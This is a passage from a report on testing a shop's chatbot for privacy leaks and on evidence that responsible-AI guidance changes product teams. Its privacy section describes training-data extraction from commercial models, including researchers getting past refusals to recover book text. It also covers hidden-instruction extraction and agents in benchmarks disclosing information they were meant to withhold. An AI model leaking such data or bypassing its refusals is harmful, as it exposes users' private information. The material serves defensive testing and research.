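The shop controls the accounts, documents and tools behind its chatbot, so it can test these itself. Its supplier trained the model, so the shop has little chance of finding out what training text the model might reproduce.

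### Reproducing training text

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that larger models memorise more, as do models that see the same text repeatedly in training. A phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages is therefore at greater risk of leaking than one that appears once. Rare records are also at risk because models tend to memorise unusual data first, as France's data protection authority (CNIL) warns in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026).

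The usual memorisation test works like this:

1. The tester takes a passage of 100 tokens from the training data. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens.
3. A program compares the model's continuation with the real next 50 tokens and counts an exact match as a success.
4. The tester repeats this with thousands of passages to get a success rate.
5. The tester does the same with similar text that the model has never seen.

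The last step is necessary because some text is easy to guess. A model that has never seen a particular shop's returns policy could still complete "items must be unused and in their original" with "packaging".

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles dated after the data ended. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages, but also about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. When it had to supply 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and just one unseen passage, which turned out not to be new to the model. The longer test therefore gives much better evidence of memorisation.

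A tester who can see the model's probabilities can learn more than whether one attempt succeeded. The chance of producing a whole ending is the product of the chances of its tokens. If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, the chance of the complete ending is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a single random attempt would nearly always miss it. Cooper and colleagues compare a passage's score with the scores of N unseen passages:

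p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 5,000 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage under test, p is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A score that high would be very unusual for text the model hadn't seen, so the tester can reasonably conclude that the model memorised the passage. The strength of this conclusion depends on how similar the unseen passages are to the tested ones. The Wikipedia comparison, for instance, assumes that articles from 2024 are about as predictable as slightly older ones.

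Text that a model has memorised can still be practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author and found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the earlier book. But an attacker who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to recover only about 12% of the book word for word. Some passages were so unlikely to be generated that extracting one would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

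A failed extraction doesn't show that the model never memorised the text, because a different prompt might work.

### Extraction from commercial models

In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output training text by giving it simple, repetitive prompts. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages, some of which contained personal details. The result showed that training a model to behave as a helpful assistant could hide memorised text without removing it.

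AI companies have since added refusals and filters, and some have reduced memorisation itself. *VaultGemma* (2025), a Google technical report, shows the memorisation rate falling across successive versions of Gemma. But researchers could still extract memorised text from commercial products in 2025. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and the researchers recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but after getting past the refusals, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude and only 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

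These were the best results, and the settings differed between models, so they don't rank the models by risk. Most of the experiments, which covered 11 books in copyright, recovered 10% of the text or less. Famous novels also appear many times online, unlike most people's addresses. But the study shows that a company can't assume its safeguards will stop a model from reciting what it has memorised. All four models now have successors, which might do better or worse.

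### Planted marker strings

A developer who trains a model can plant made-up strings, called canaries, in the training data and check later whether the model has memorised them. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) describes the method.

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its supplier's model (trains it further) on 50,000 old customer chats. Before training, it adds an invented sentence to the chats, "Maria Example's delivery code is 483920", with the six digits picked at random. After training, it uses the model to calculate the probability of the sentence with each of the million possible codes, and ranks the codes from most to least probable. If 483920 comes first, the model has almost certainly memorised it, because a code the model had learned nothing about would land at a random place in the ranking.

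Carlini and colleagues turn the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

A code that ranks first out of a million scores about 19.9, and one ranked halfway down scores 1. The shop could plant some codes once and others 10 or 100 times to see how often a code must appear before the model memorises it. The 999,999 unused codes are an ideal comparison group because the planted code was picked at random from the same million.

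Canaries show how easily the model memorises random digits, but it may memorise names and phrases in real chats more easily or less easily. The shop also has to plant canaries before training, so it can't use them to test a finished model from a supplier.

### Why membership inference can mislead

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, even if the model never repeats it. The answer can itself be private. For example, anyone who learns that a cancer clinic's model was trained on Anna's record also learns that she was a patient.

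The test usually relies on models being more confident about data they were trained on. In an example from CNIL, a company trains a model on households' electricity use to recognise their appliances. Only a few of these households own a certain appliance, and the model is noticeably more confident about them than about homes outside the training data that also own one. An attacker could use the difference to work out which homes supplied the data.

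A model can be confident about a standard bank letter even if it never trained on that letter, because all such letters are alike. If the known training records come from 2022 and the comparison records from 2025, a test that seems to detect whether a record was in the training data may only be detecting newer names and events.

An outsider can't easily rule out these explanations. To measure how often the test raises a false alarm about a particular document, they would have to retrain the model without that document, which they can't do. Zhang, Das and colleagues made this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). They accept extraction of the data itself and tests on planted canaries as sound evidence.

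When few of the records tested were in the training data, a test for identifying them can produce more false alarms than correct results. If 100 of 10,000 people's records were in the training data, a test that caught half of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 50 people correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

Membership inference is still useful to a developer who has the training records and a fair comparison group. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to filter out generated text that probably isn't memorised.

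### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's influence at every training step and adding random noise. Training meets the standard if the following holds for any two datasets, A and B, that differ in one record, and for any possible result:

P(result after training on A) ≤ e^ε × P(result after training on B) + δ

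A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Google trained VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, if an output had a one in 10,000 chance when the model was trained without a certain piece of text, training with that text could raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in 10,000.

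VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If somebody's address appears in seven sequences, the standard calculation multiplies ε by seven, which raises the permitted factor from 7.4 to more than a million. That is practically no guarantee, although the real leak may be far smaller. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and says it counts each copy separately.

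Google also ran the memorisation test on about a million training passages. It detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, even when it counted copies with small differences, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model.

Training a model to protect privacy also makes it less capable. VaultGemma answered 52% of easy school science questions correctly, while a Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 71%. On trivia questions, the scores were 11% and 40%. Gemma 3 is also a newer generation, so the privacy protection may not explain the whole gap. Google judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

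A developer could apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which would protect the shop's old chats but not the data the supplier used to train the model earlier. Applying it at either stage would not stop a chatbot from revealing an address it has just looked up in the order records.

### Data from another customer's account

To test whether one customer can see another's data, the shop can reuse the 20 invented customers from its security test and give each one a street name that exists nowhere else. A tester logs in as each customer and asks about the other 19, which makes 380 combinations. A simple program then searches every reply for a street that belongs to another customer. The search doesn't need an automated grader, but it would miss a reply that describes the address without naming the street.

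The tester should also have many customers use the chatbot at once, since some faults appear only when sessions overlap. For example, the shop might save money by storing and reusing answers to common questions. If it stores "Your parcel is going to 12 Larkmoor Street", the next person who asks where their parcel is could get that answer. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations needs further tests, such as checking whether a customer's details disappear after they delete their account.

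Public benchmarks are little help in testing for privacy leaks. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the recent ones that run agents in realistic settings use agents that work for a single user.

### Documents and instructions the chatbot can read

Many chatbots search a company's documents before answering. The shop's chatbot might search its returns policy and product manuals, but somebody could accidentally add a folder of staff complaints to the same index. A tester can put an invented document containing a unique phrase in each folder, then ask the chatbot about each document's contents as a customer, a shop assistant and a manager.

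The tester should check which documents the software passed to the model as well as what the chatbot said. If the software retrieves a staff complaint in response to a customer's question, the test has failed even if the reply doesn't mention it, because a differently worded question or a prompt injection might reveal it. To prevent this, the software should check permissions before it passes a document to the model. The tester should repeat the test after somebody loses access to a folder, since the search index may still hold an old copy.

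The shop can put another unique phrase in the chatbot's hidden instructions and search its replies for that phrase. Models have often revealed their hidden instructions under repeated attack, so the shop shouldn't put passwords or personal data there.

### Sharing the right information with the wrong person

A chatbot can leak private information by repeating something it was allowed to read. Tests of this problem usually start from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which people share it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect a doctor to see but not a bank's loan officer.

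Suppose the shop's chatbot arranges the return of a faulty hearing aid. The courier needs to know the address and collection time, but not what is in the parcel. The quality team needs to know about the fault, but not who the customer is. A tester can ask the chatbot to write both messages, then check each for unnecessary personal details and for missing information, since a blank message would pass the first check.

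*CI-Work* (2026) used this two-sided design to test agents on office tasks. Each scenario normally contained four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the agent should have withheld. Agents broke the privacy rules in between 15.8% of cases (DeepSeek-R1) and 50.9% (Grok-3). Agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. A developer who makes an agent more helpful therefore needs to test it for leaks again. GPT-5.2 both wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 were also more than a year old when the paper came out.

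Newer models haven't eliminated the problem. *AgentCIScope* (2026) includes an example with GPT-6 Astra. A human resources employee asks an agent to use emails and documents to send an update about a job candidate, and the agent discloses information it should have withheld.

Testers should watch what an agent does as well as ask it what would be appropriate. Early benchmarks mostly had models judge written scenarios, but *MPCI-Bench* (2026) reports that later work found models' judgments differed from their behaviour when they carried out tasks. The rule for counting leaks also matters. AgentDAM, a benchmark for agents that use websites, counts a leak whenever an agent uses the sensitive data in its instructions, whoever receives it. This rule is easy to score, but it works only for tasks that never require the data.

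Most of these tests also cover one task at a time, so they could miss an agent that reads about a customer's illness while handling a complaint on Monday, then mentions it in a message to a courier on Thursday. *PrivacyFlow* found no existing benchmark that followed a single agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment. The shop could run such a test with one invented customer and a week of requests.

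Models can also infer facts that nobody gave them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues had language models guess details such as income and location from people's Reddit comments, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. To test the shop's chatbot, a tester could invent a customer who has bought folic acid and a book of baby names, then ask for gift ideas from another person's account on the same family plan. The chatbot shouldn't mention a pregnancy, since doing so could hurt somebody even if the guess is wrong. The tester should repeat the request with a customer who bought neither item, to see whether the purchases caused any such remark.

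### Which tests a developer can run

| Test | Shop using another company's model | Maker of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing training text | Roughly; it can try text it suspects was in the training data | Yes, with known training data and exact probabilities |
| Canaries | Only in data it uses for fine-tuning | Yes |
| Membership inference | Mainly for its own fine-tuning data | Yes |
| Another customer's data | Yes | No; it has no access to the shop's accounts |
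| Private documents and instructions | Yes | No; it can only test invented examples |
| Sharing in context and inferring facts | Yes, for its own tasks | Only in general scenarios |

Like a shop, Ahmed and colleagues could send prompts and read answers but couldn't see the model's probabilities. A shop might try a few dozen passages, but finding no leaks would be weak evidence that the model doesn't leak.

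Fine-tuning adds a second set of data to test for leaks. CNIL describes a hospital that takes a model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports, after replacing the patients' names with codes. Simple questions extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop testing and assume the reports are as easy to extract as the public text, or it can try more difficult attacks to find out how exposed they are. CNIL recommends trying easy attacks first because difficult ones take considerable skill and computing power.

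### Whether to protect the outputs or the model

Google and European regulators disagree about where to focus privacy protection. Google's policy paper *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024) recommends focusing on the outputs of finished products. Google argues that leaks often happen when people use a product, and that developers have more ways to prevent them at that stage, such as filters and limits on what the product does with personal data.

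It also gives reasons not to restrict training data too tightly. Models need names and facts about people to write about history or the news. Filters also make mistakes. For example, Google found that one type of identifier it considered removing had the same format as the coordinates of a box in an image. Removing one person's influence from a finished model was still an unsolved research problem, and retraining was extremely expensive. Google has a commercial interest in this argument because it trains models on public data, but the technical difficulties are real. Google also supports some measures before training, such as removing duplicates and, in some cases, payment card details, and it acknowledges that output safeguards aren't perfect.

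The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, reasons in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could, by reasonable means, extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data by asking it questions. Otherwise, data protection law applies to the model.

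Testing the model without its output filter matters because the filter protects only the product that contains it. A person who downloads an open model, or steals a closed one, can run it without the filter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists tests that regulators may look for, including membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data) and attempts to make the model repeat training text. It cautions that passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

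CNIL's guidance partly allows for Google's approach. If a company builds a product around a model that contains personal data, use of the product may fall outside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provided the product's safeguards make extracting that data sufficiently unlikely. The company must always support that claim by testing the product with attacks.

European regulators have since paid more attention to training data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), still a draft, suggests that companies exclude some kinds of data and some websites before they collect anything. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced on 4 December that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents could read. The regulator considers such training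 unlawful and a serious intrusion, partly because the people who wrote to the agent's user probably don't know about it. Its objection would apply even if no message ever appeared in an output.

A second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), may change how regulators apply these rules. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. The rules might therefore apply differently to a supplier that holds a model's parameters and a shop that can only send the model questions. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

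Google's advice covers the leaks that are more likely at the shop, whose chatbot handles customers' addresses every day. But the regulators' concern also affects the shop. When a model retains personal data, the EDPB expects regulators to consider whether a company using it checked appropriately that the maker hadn't trained it unlawfully. The shop can't repeat the supplier's memorisation tests, so it would have to ask the supplier which attacks it tried, on what data, and what they extracted.

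## Controlled experiments on whether guidance works

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a guide from what a careful team would have done anyway. Researchers have used them to measure users' opinions of products, developers' choices and the problems developers can foresee. These outcomes all come well before any harm to customers.

### How often anyone checks

Berman and colleagues began with 243 tools for responsible AI development. They dropped those that had disappeared or didn't fit their definition, which left 145, and picked 27 of these to cover a range of types and makers. The 27 include software for finding unfairness in a model, templates for documenting data, and workshop guides. Because the researchers chose for variety, their sample can't give exact percentages for the field, but it does show how such tools are usually evaluated. Evaluators hold a workshop, go through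 a worked example or watch people try the tool, often with participants from their own network or company.

Of the four publications that discussed effectiveness, two studied what they called "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Neither setting can show whether a released product harms fewer people. The third publication asserted that a workshop guide had an impact on society because it was effective. The fourth noted only that measures of users' experience capture part of what makes a project succeed.

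Most of the studies also had people use the tool alone. In one study, each participant played the decision-maker for a team and was given a notebook of analysis, supposedly by a colleague, so participants never had to persuade anybody.

A later review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), covered far more tools, with 226 drawn from an initial set of 1,313 papers. It found evidence of some kind of validation for 82 of them (36%), including Microsoft's red-teaming tool PyRIT. Even a hypothetical case study or a test of the tool's own code counted as validation. Showing that a tool works as intended doesn't show that it changes the products teams release.

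Kuehnert and colleagues looked only for validation done before publication, so some of the other tools may have been tested later. They suggest that toolmakers who consulted experts during development may see no need for a separate test. They worry that untested tools give organisations a false sense of assurance. Just under half of the 82 validated tools dealt with testing, and about a quarter with monitoring after release.

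### Whether users prefer products that follow the guidelines

Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran one experiment on each of Microsoft's 18 guidelines for designers in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, including Saleema Amershi, the lead author of the guidelines.

Participants read short descriptions of two fictional products, Kelso and Ione, rather than using them. The products differed only in whether they followed the guideline. In the experiment on making clear what a system can do, both products coached people practising a presentation. One listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words like "um", while the other gave only a general statement that it would help improve the user's style. Participants rated each product on 13 scales, including feeling in control, trust, and how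 useful the product seemed, and then chose the one they would rather use.

Li and colleagues recruited 1,300 people in the United States through a website for paid online tasks. They discarded two of the 18 experiments because too few readers had noticed the intended difference. One of the two was about telling users how well a system works, which is important for safety. The cautious description said the product offered slide designs "you might like", and the overconfident one said "you will like". Of 60 attentive readers, 22 couldn't tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Customers using a real chatbot may be just as likely to miss such a hint.

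The other 16 experiments had 1,043 participants who passed an attention check, and 87% of them preferred the product that followed the guideline. The share ranged from 61% for the guideline on showing information relevant to the user's situation to 98% for the one on explaining why the system did something. Each experiment used its own products and features, so these figures are not a ranking of the guidelines.

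This is good evidence that people like the designs Microsoft recommends, at least when they read descriptions of them. In that respect, Microsoft can fairly call its guidelines evidence-based. But Li and colleagues studied how each guideline affects users' perceptions, and took its effectiveness as established by earlier research. Their method also could not show whether following a guideline changes how often a product goes wrong, because both descriptions in each pair ended with the same sentence about mistakes, for example that the product "sometimes made mistakes, but most of the time worked well".

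A product can become more dangerous as people come to like it. In the experiment on explanations, readers trusted a product more when its description said an explanation was available, even though the description never gave one. Li and colleagues warn that such trust may be misplaced. In another experiment, 18 of 69 people preferred a writing assistant that bluntly said "You made a mistake" to one that made polite suggestions. Thirteen of the 18 liked the tone, which some readers took as a sign of confidence. If the shop's chatbot gives wrong advice about mixing cleaning products, a customer who trusts it because it sounds confident, or because it has a button marked "Why this answer?", is more likely to follow the advice.

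One of the 13 scales covered harm, but only the harm readers expected. Readers can't tell from a paragraph whether a product will leak someone's address, and that person may not be a user of the product. Li and colleagues also limited the descriptions to office software, excluding products such as self-driving cars and healthcare applications on the grounds that experts, not consumers, should assess those. Earlier research suggests that attitudes reported in such surveys predict behaviour, but Li and colleagues accept that reading about a product is not an exact substitute for using it.

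Averages can also hide that a design works badly for some people. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the same 16 experiments using answers from 1,016 participants about how they approach technology, such as whether they avoid risks or enjoy tinkering. Splitting the results by these styles revealed 112 patterns that the overall figures had hidden. A team that tested a design only on its own engineers could easily miss such differences.

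### Whether a code of ethics changes developers' decisions

Guidance for developers can only work if it changes what they decide. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. The ACM says the code is meant as a basis for ethical decisions.

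The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, most of them taken from questions programmers had posted online. Each had two possible actions and an "unsure" option.

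McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. Excluding the two students who neither opened the code of ethics nor stayed on the background page for at least 30 seconds did not change this result. The researchers did not track this for the professionals, some of whom may have skipped the code altogether.

A code of ethics could do little to improve the answers to some of the dilemmas. In one, participants chose between copying the company's source code to a personal drive to finish work at home and staying late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% of both the group with the code of ethics and the group without it chose to stay late. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code of ethics adds to a general reminder.

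The samples were too small to rule out a useful effect. On a dilemma about collecting users' data, 15 of the 29 students with the code chose the second option, compared with 12 of the 34 without it. This gap of 16 percentage points could easily be chance in groups of this size. Among the professionals, if half of the comparison group chose a particular action, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code shifted that share by about 27 points. Correcting for 11 comparisons increases the shift needed. The study would probably have missed an improvement in one decision in ten, which would be well worth having.

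Several earlier experiments in other professions found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics, but others found no effect. All of this evidence concerns general principles and what people say they would do. A testing guide is more concrete. It can tell a developer to log in as one customer and ask for another's address, which is much easier to act on than a statement that honesty matters. The null result is therefore a reason to doubt statements of principle, but weaker evidence against step-by-step instructions.

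One incidental finding looked more promising. One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to cheat on pollution tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, while the other students were significantly more willing to do so. This comparison wasn't randomized, so the students who mentioned the scandal may already have cared more about ethics. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they could see how their choices resemble cases from the news.

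### Whether a tool helps developers foresee harm

Farsight, a tool from Google researchers, does something close to that. It works inside the software developers use to write prompts, which are instructions for a language model. If a developer at the shop wrote a prompt for answering questions about cleaning products, Farsight would search a database of AI incidents for related news stories. It would also use a language model to suggest who might use the chatbot, who else it could affect and how these people might be harmed. The developer can edit these suggestions or add to them in a branching diagram.

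Developers may need such reminders to think about harm. While designing *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who wrote AI prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harm while writing them, but none of the six without that expertise did.

The main study had 42 participants, also from Google, and used random assignment. Each person went through at least three rounds:

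1. They spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause, without help.
2. They spent up to 25 minutes on a tool that detects toxic text, using Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide.
3. They spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an article summariser, again without help.

The written guide was an ordinary online document that combined an exercise from Microsoft with a list of 20 types of harm. It therefore resembles the platforms' own guidance more closely than anything else in these experiments.

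Fourteen people used each aid in the second round. Between the first and third rounds, those who had used Farsight added an average of 2.4 harms to their lists, and those who had used the simpler version added 3.0. The average among those who had used the written guide fell by 0.1. All three groups had the same amount of practice, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some people, because three of them listed noticeably fewer harms afterwards.

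Despite this poor result, the guide did have some effect. Several people who used it said they had begun to follow its structure or use its list of harms as a mental checklist. With all three aids, more participants started by considering who would use the product and in what situation, whereas most had earlier started with technical faults. This shift was strongest with Farsight.

A long list of harms is useful only if it includes the ones that matter. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid participants had used. The average scores did not change significantly after any of the aids. If a list grows while its average scores stay the same, it should contain more serious harms in total. But the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect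 agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, when one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale.

Low agreement on this scale makes the quality of the lists hard to judge. It also matters for the written guides, which ask teams to rank risks by likelihood and severity. If seven people with experience in responsible AI can't agree on which harms are serious, three developers at the shop may spend their testing time on the wrong ones.

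The experiment ended with participants' lists of harms, before anyone built a product or fixed a fault. The final round came directly after the second, so the gains might have faded within a week. Farsight also didn't help participants prevent the harms. Some thought of safeguards anyway, such as human review or a way for people to appeal, and one said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building. Another felt anxious about possible misuse that they could do little to stop. Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources, and recommend that future tools suggest what to do about each harm.

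### What programmers do when somebody mentions security

Security researchers have also inspected the code that people write. In experiments published in 2017 and 2018, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked computer science students to program user registration for a website. They told some students to store passwords securely and gave the others no instruction about security. The students without the instruction generally did not store passwords securely, while those who received it were much more likely to try.

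Students often said they would have done better for a real company, so in 2019 the same research group hired freelance developers for a similar job. The freelancers also generally did not store passwords securely unless asked to, and some used outdated methods.

The source of advice can also matter. In a 2016 experiment, Yasemin Acar and colleagues had 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, write code that affected security and privacy. They restricted some to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and others to books or the official documentation. The Stack Overflow group wrote significantly less secure code than the others. But they had less trouble getting their programs to work than the group with official documentation, so developers on a deadline may well prefer Stack Overflow.

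These results carry over to generative AI in one important respect, which is that developers concentrate on what they are asked to build and leave out safety work that nobody mentions. At the shop, a requirement in the project plan that a tester try to get another customer's address from the chatbot before it launches might achieve more than a link to a 50-page guide.

The comparison is less useful for predicting how much improvement to expect. Programmers have a well-known method for storing passwords, and an expert can check in minutes whether somebody has used it. Teams have no such method for keeping a chatbot from giving bad advice, and they have to keep testing as the model changes. A person who follows a one-line instruction in an afternoon may also ignore a guide that takes weeks to apply. Even some of the students whom the researchers explicitly told to store passwords securely failed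 to do so.

### Designing the missing trial

None of these experiments followed product teams from when they received guidance to when customers used their products. A trial that did would have to randomise whole teams, because a developer who has read a guide still needs colleagues to fix the faults. It should include small companies like the shop as well as large ones. Berman and colleagues point out that volunteers recruited through researchers' contacts may care more than most developers about responsible AI, which would make a guide look better than it is.

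Choosing a comparison group is difficult because researchers can't stop teams from reading the platforms' public guides, and it would be wrong to ask anyone to skip safety tests. One group could carry on as usual, while a second received a guide and a day's training. A third could receive the same plus two weeks set aside for testing and a rule that a named manager must review the results before launch. If only the third group improved, the time and the rule probably made the difference, and rewriting the guide would achieve little.

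Teams in the same office also talk to one another, so guidance given to one team may reach teams meant to work without it. Education researchers face the same problem when pupils change classes during a study. Randomising whole companies, or departments that rarely work together, would limit it, although the trial would then need more companies or departments.

Berman and colleagues recommend setting out, step by step, how a tool should lead to its intended result, and measuring each step where possible. They found no agreed measures for doing this in responsible AI. For a testing guide, the measures could look like this:

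| Step | What the researchers would count |
|---|---|
| The team acts on the guide | Recommended tests that the team ran, according to its computer logs |
| The tests find faults | Share of 20 known faults that the team finds in a practice copy of its product |
| Somebody fixes the faults | Share of the faults found that outside testers can no longer reproduce at launch |
| Fewer people come to harm | Confirmed injuries, privacy breaches and financial losses per million conversations in the first year |

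The researchers should define a confirmed harm before the trial starts, and the people who investigate complaints shouldn't know which group a product belongs to. The researchers would also have to look for harm in the same way in every group. Teams with the guide might monitor their products more closely and so report more incidents, which would make the guide seem to cause harm. The people whom a product could hurt should help decide what counts as harm, as Berman and colleagues suggest for tools meant to protect particular communities.

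A trial that counts actual harms has to be very large. Suppose one product in ten causes at least one serious harm in its first year, and the guide cuts this to one in 20. Researchers would need about 430 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Comparing violation rates on a hidden set of test questions would require far fewer. If the guide lowered the average rate from 4% to 2%, and teams typically differed from their group's average by three percentage points, about 36 teams in each group would be enough. The hidden set should also include harmless questions, to catch excessive refusals.

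The smaller trial is the realistic one to start with, although a lower violation rate is only indirect evidence of less harm. A large platform could run it mostly with its own staff. When Google or Microsoft next revises its guidance, it could give the new edition, with training, to a random half of its product teams and to the rest six months later. The company could compare the two groups fairly during those six months. Outside researchers should write the hidden questions and hold the results, and the company should agree to publication before anyone knows the results.

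## Interviews and field studies of product teams

Researchers mostly study how testing guidance is used at work by asking the people who are supposed to use it. These people can describe how they use a guide and what gets in their way, but they seldom know how much harm it prevented. For example, a designer may remember adding a warning to a product without knowing whether it prevented an accident.

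### How people use Google's guidebook

Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, interviewed 31 people who had used the People + AI Guidebook. They came from 23 product teams at 14 organisations: nine large companies, four start-ups and one non-profit. Sixteen of the 31 worked at Google. Nearly all were designers, user researchers or product managers. Some interviewees mentioned engineers and data scientists who also used the guidebook, but the researchers couldn't recruit any.

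The Google team that publishes the guidebook carried out the study with Google's money, and the company's legal department helped review and approve the paper. Two of the five authors had earlier helped write such guidelines, though neither did the interviews. Several of the findings are still unflattering, and these deserve more weight than the praise.

Many people used the guidebook to teach and persuade as well as to design. One gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and a few based the outline of an internal course on its chapters. Others cited it in arguments, because a recommendation tied to a published guideline was more persuasive than a personal opinion.

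Eleven of the 23 teams had also written their own internal guidance, using Google's guidebook as a reference. This makes the guidebook's influence hard to trace, because a designer who follows the internal guidance may be taking Google's advice without having read the original, or may be working from a shortened version of it.

People used the chapter on data collection and evaluation least. Most said they worked with ready-made models and so saw little use for advice about data. Of the 20 interviewees who weren't in lead roles, only three had helped collect the original training data. But the chapter also contains much of the guidebook's advice on privacy. Another company trained the shop's model, so the shop's team could easily skip the chapter too and miss the advice on protecting personal information in its order records.

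Most interviewees learned of problems during testing or after launch, when users reported errors, lost trust in the product or didn't adopt it. One user researcher said that most of the lessons came from internal beta tests of a live feature, when changes were already slow and expensive. Testing found faults in such cases, but at a stage when a team has good reason not to fix them.

People who used the guidebook often believed it had improved their products, but several found the improvement hard to measure. Most spoke of results such as adoption, satisfaction, engagement and task completion rates, none of which measures harm. A chatbot that gave confident but wrong advice about cleaning products might do well on all four. The guidebook sets no standard for what is "good enough" to launch, and one interviewee wanted to know how other teams decided.

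Even when the guidebook supported a proposal, the people making it had to compete for time. When one user researcher took up the guidebook's idea of explaining the product's decisions to users, colleagues asked what priority this had and whether it belonged in the first version. The design team won the argument only after it mocked up a few designs for the product and tested them with users.

Yildirim and colleagues published these findings in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. Some teams worked on chatbots or code completion, but many built systems for recommending content, detecting fraud or forecasting finances. The study is therefore good evidence of how designers used an earlier edition of the guidebook, but weaker evidence of how teams test generative products now.

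### How teams test generative products

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held between February and May 2025, with 19 people who worked on generative AI products. Most of them built on other companies' models. Their employers ranged in size from fewer than five people to more than 500, and their products included a legal research tool, a system for writing up medical consultations and a chatbot for training staff.

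Twelve of the 19 people described "vibe checks", informal trials of the product to see whether its answers feel right. Some of these checks were fairly orderly. One designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, asked whether each reply sounded like a real person, and entered scores out of ten in a spreadsheet. Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts in the product's field, and 13 tried automated tests.

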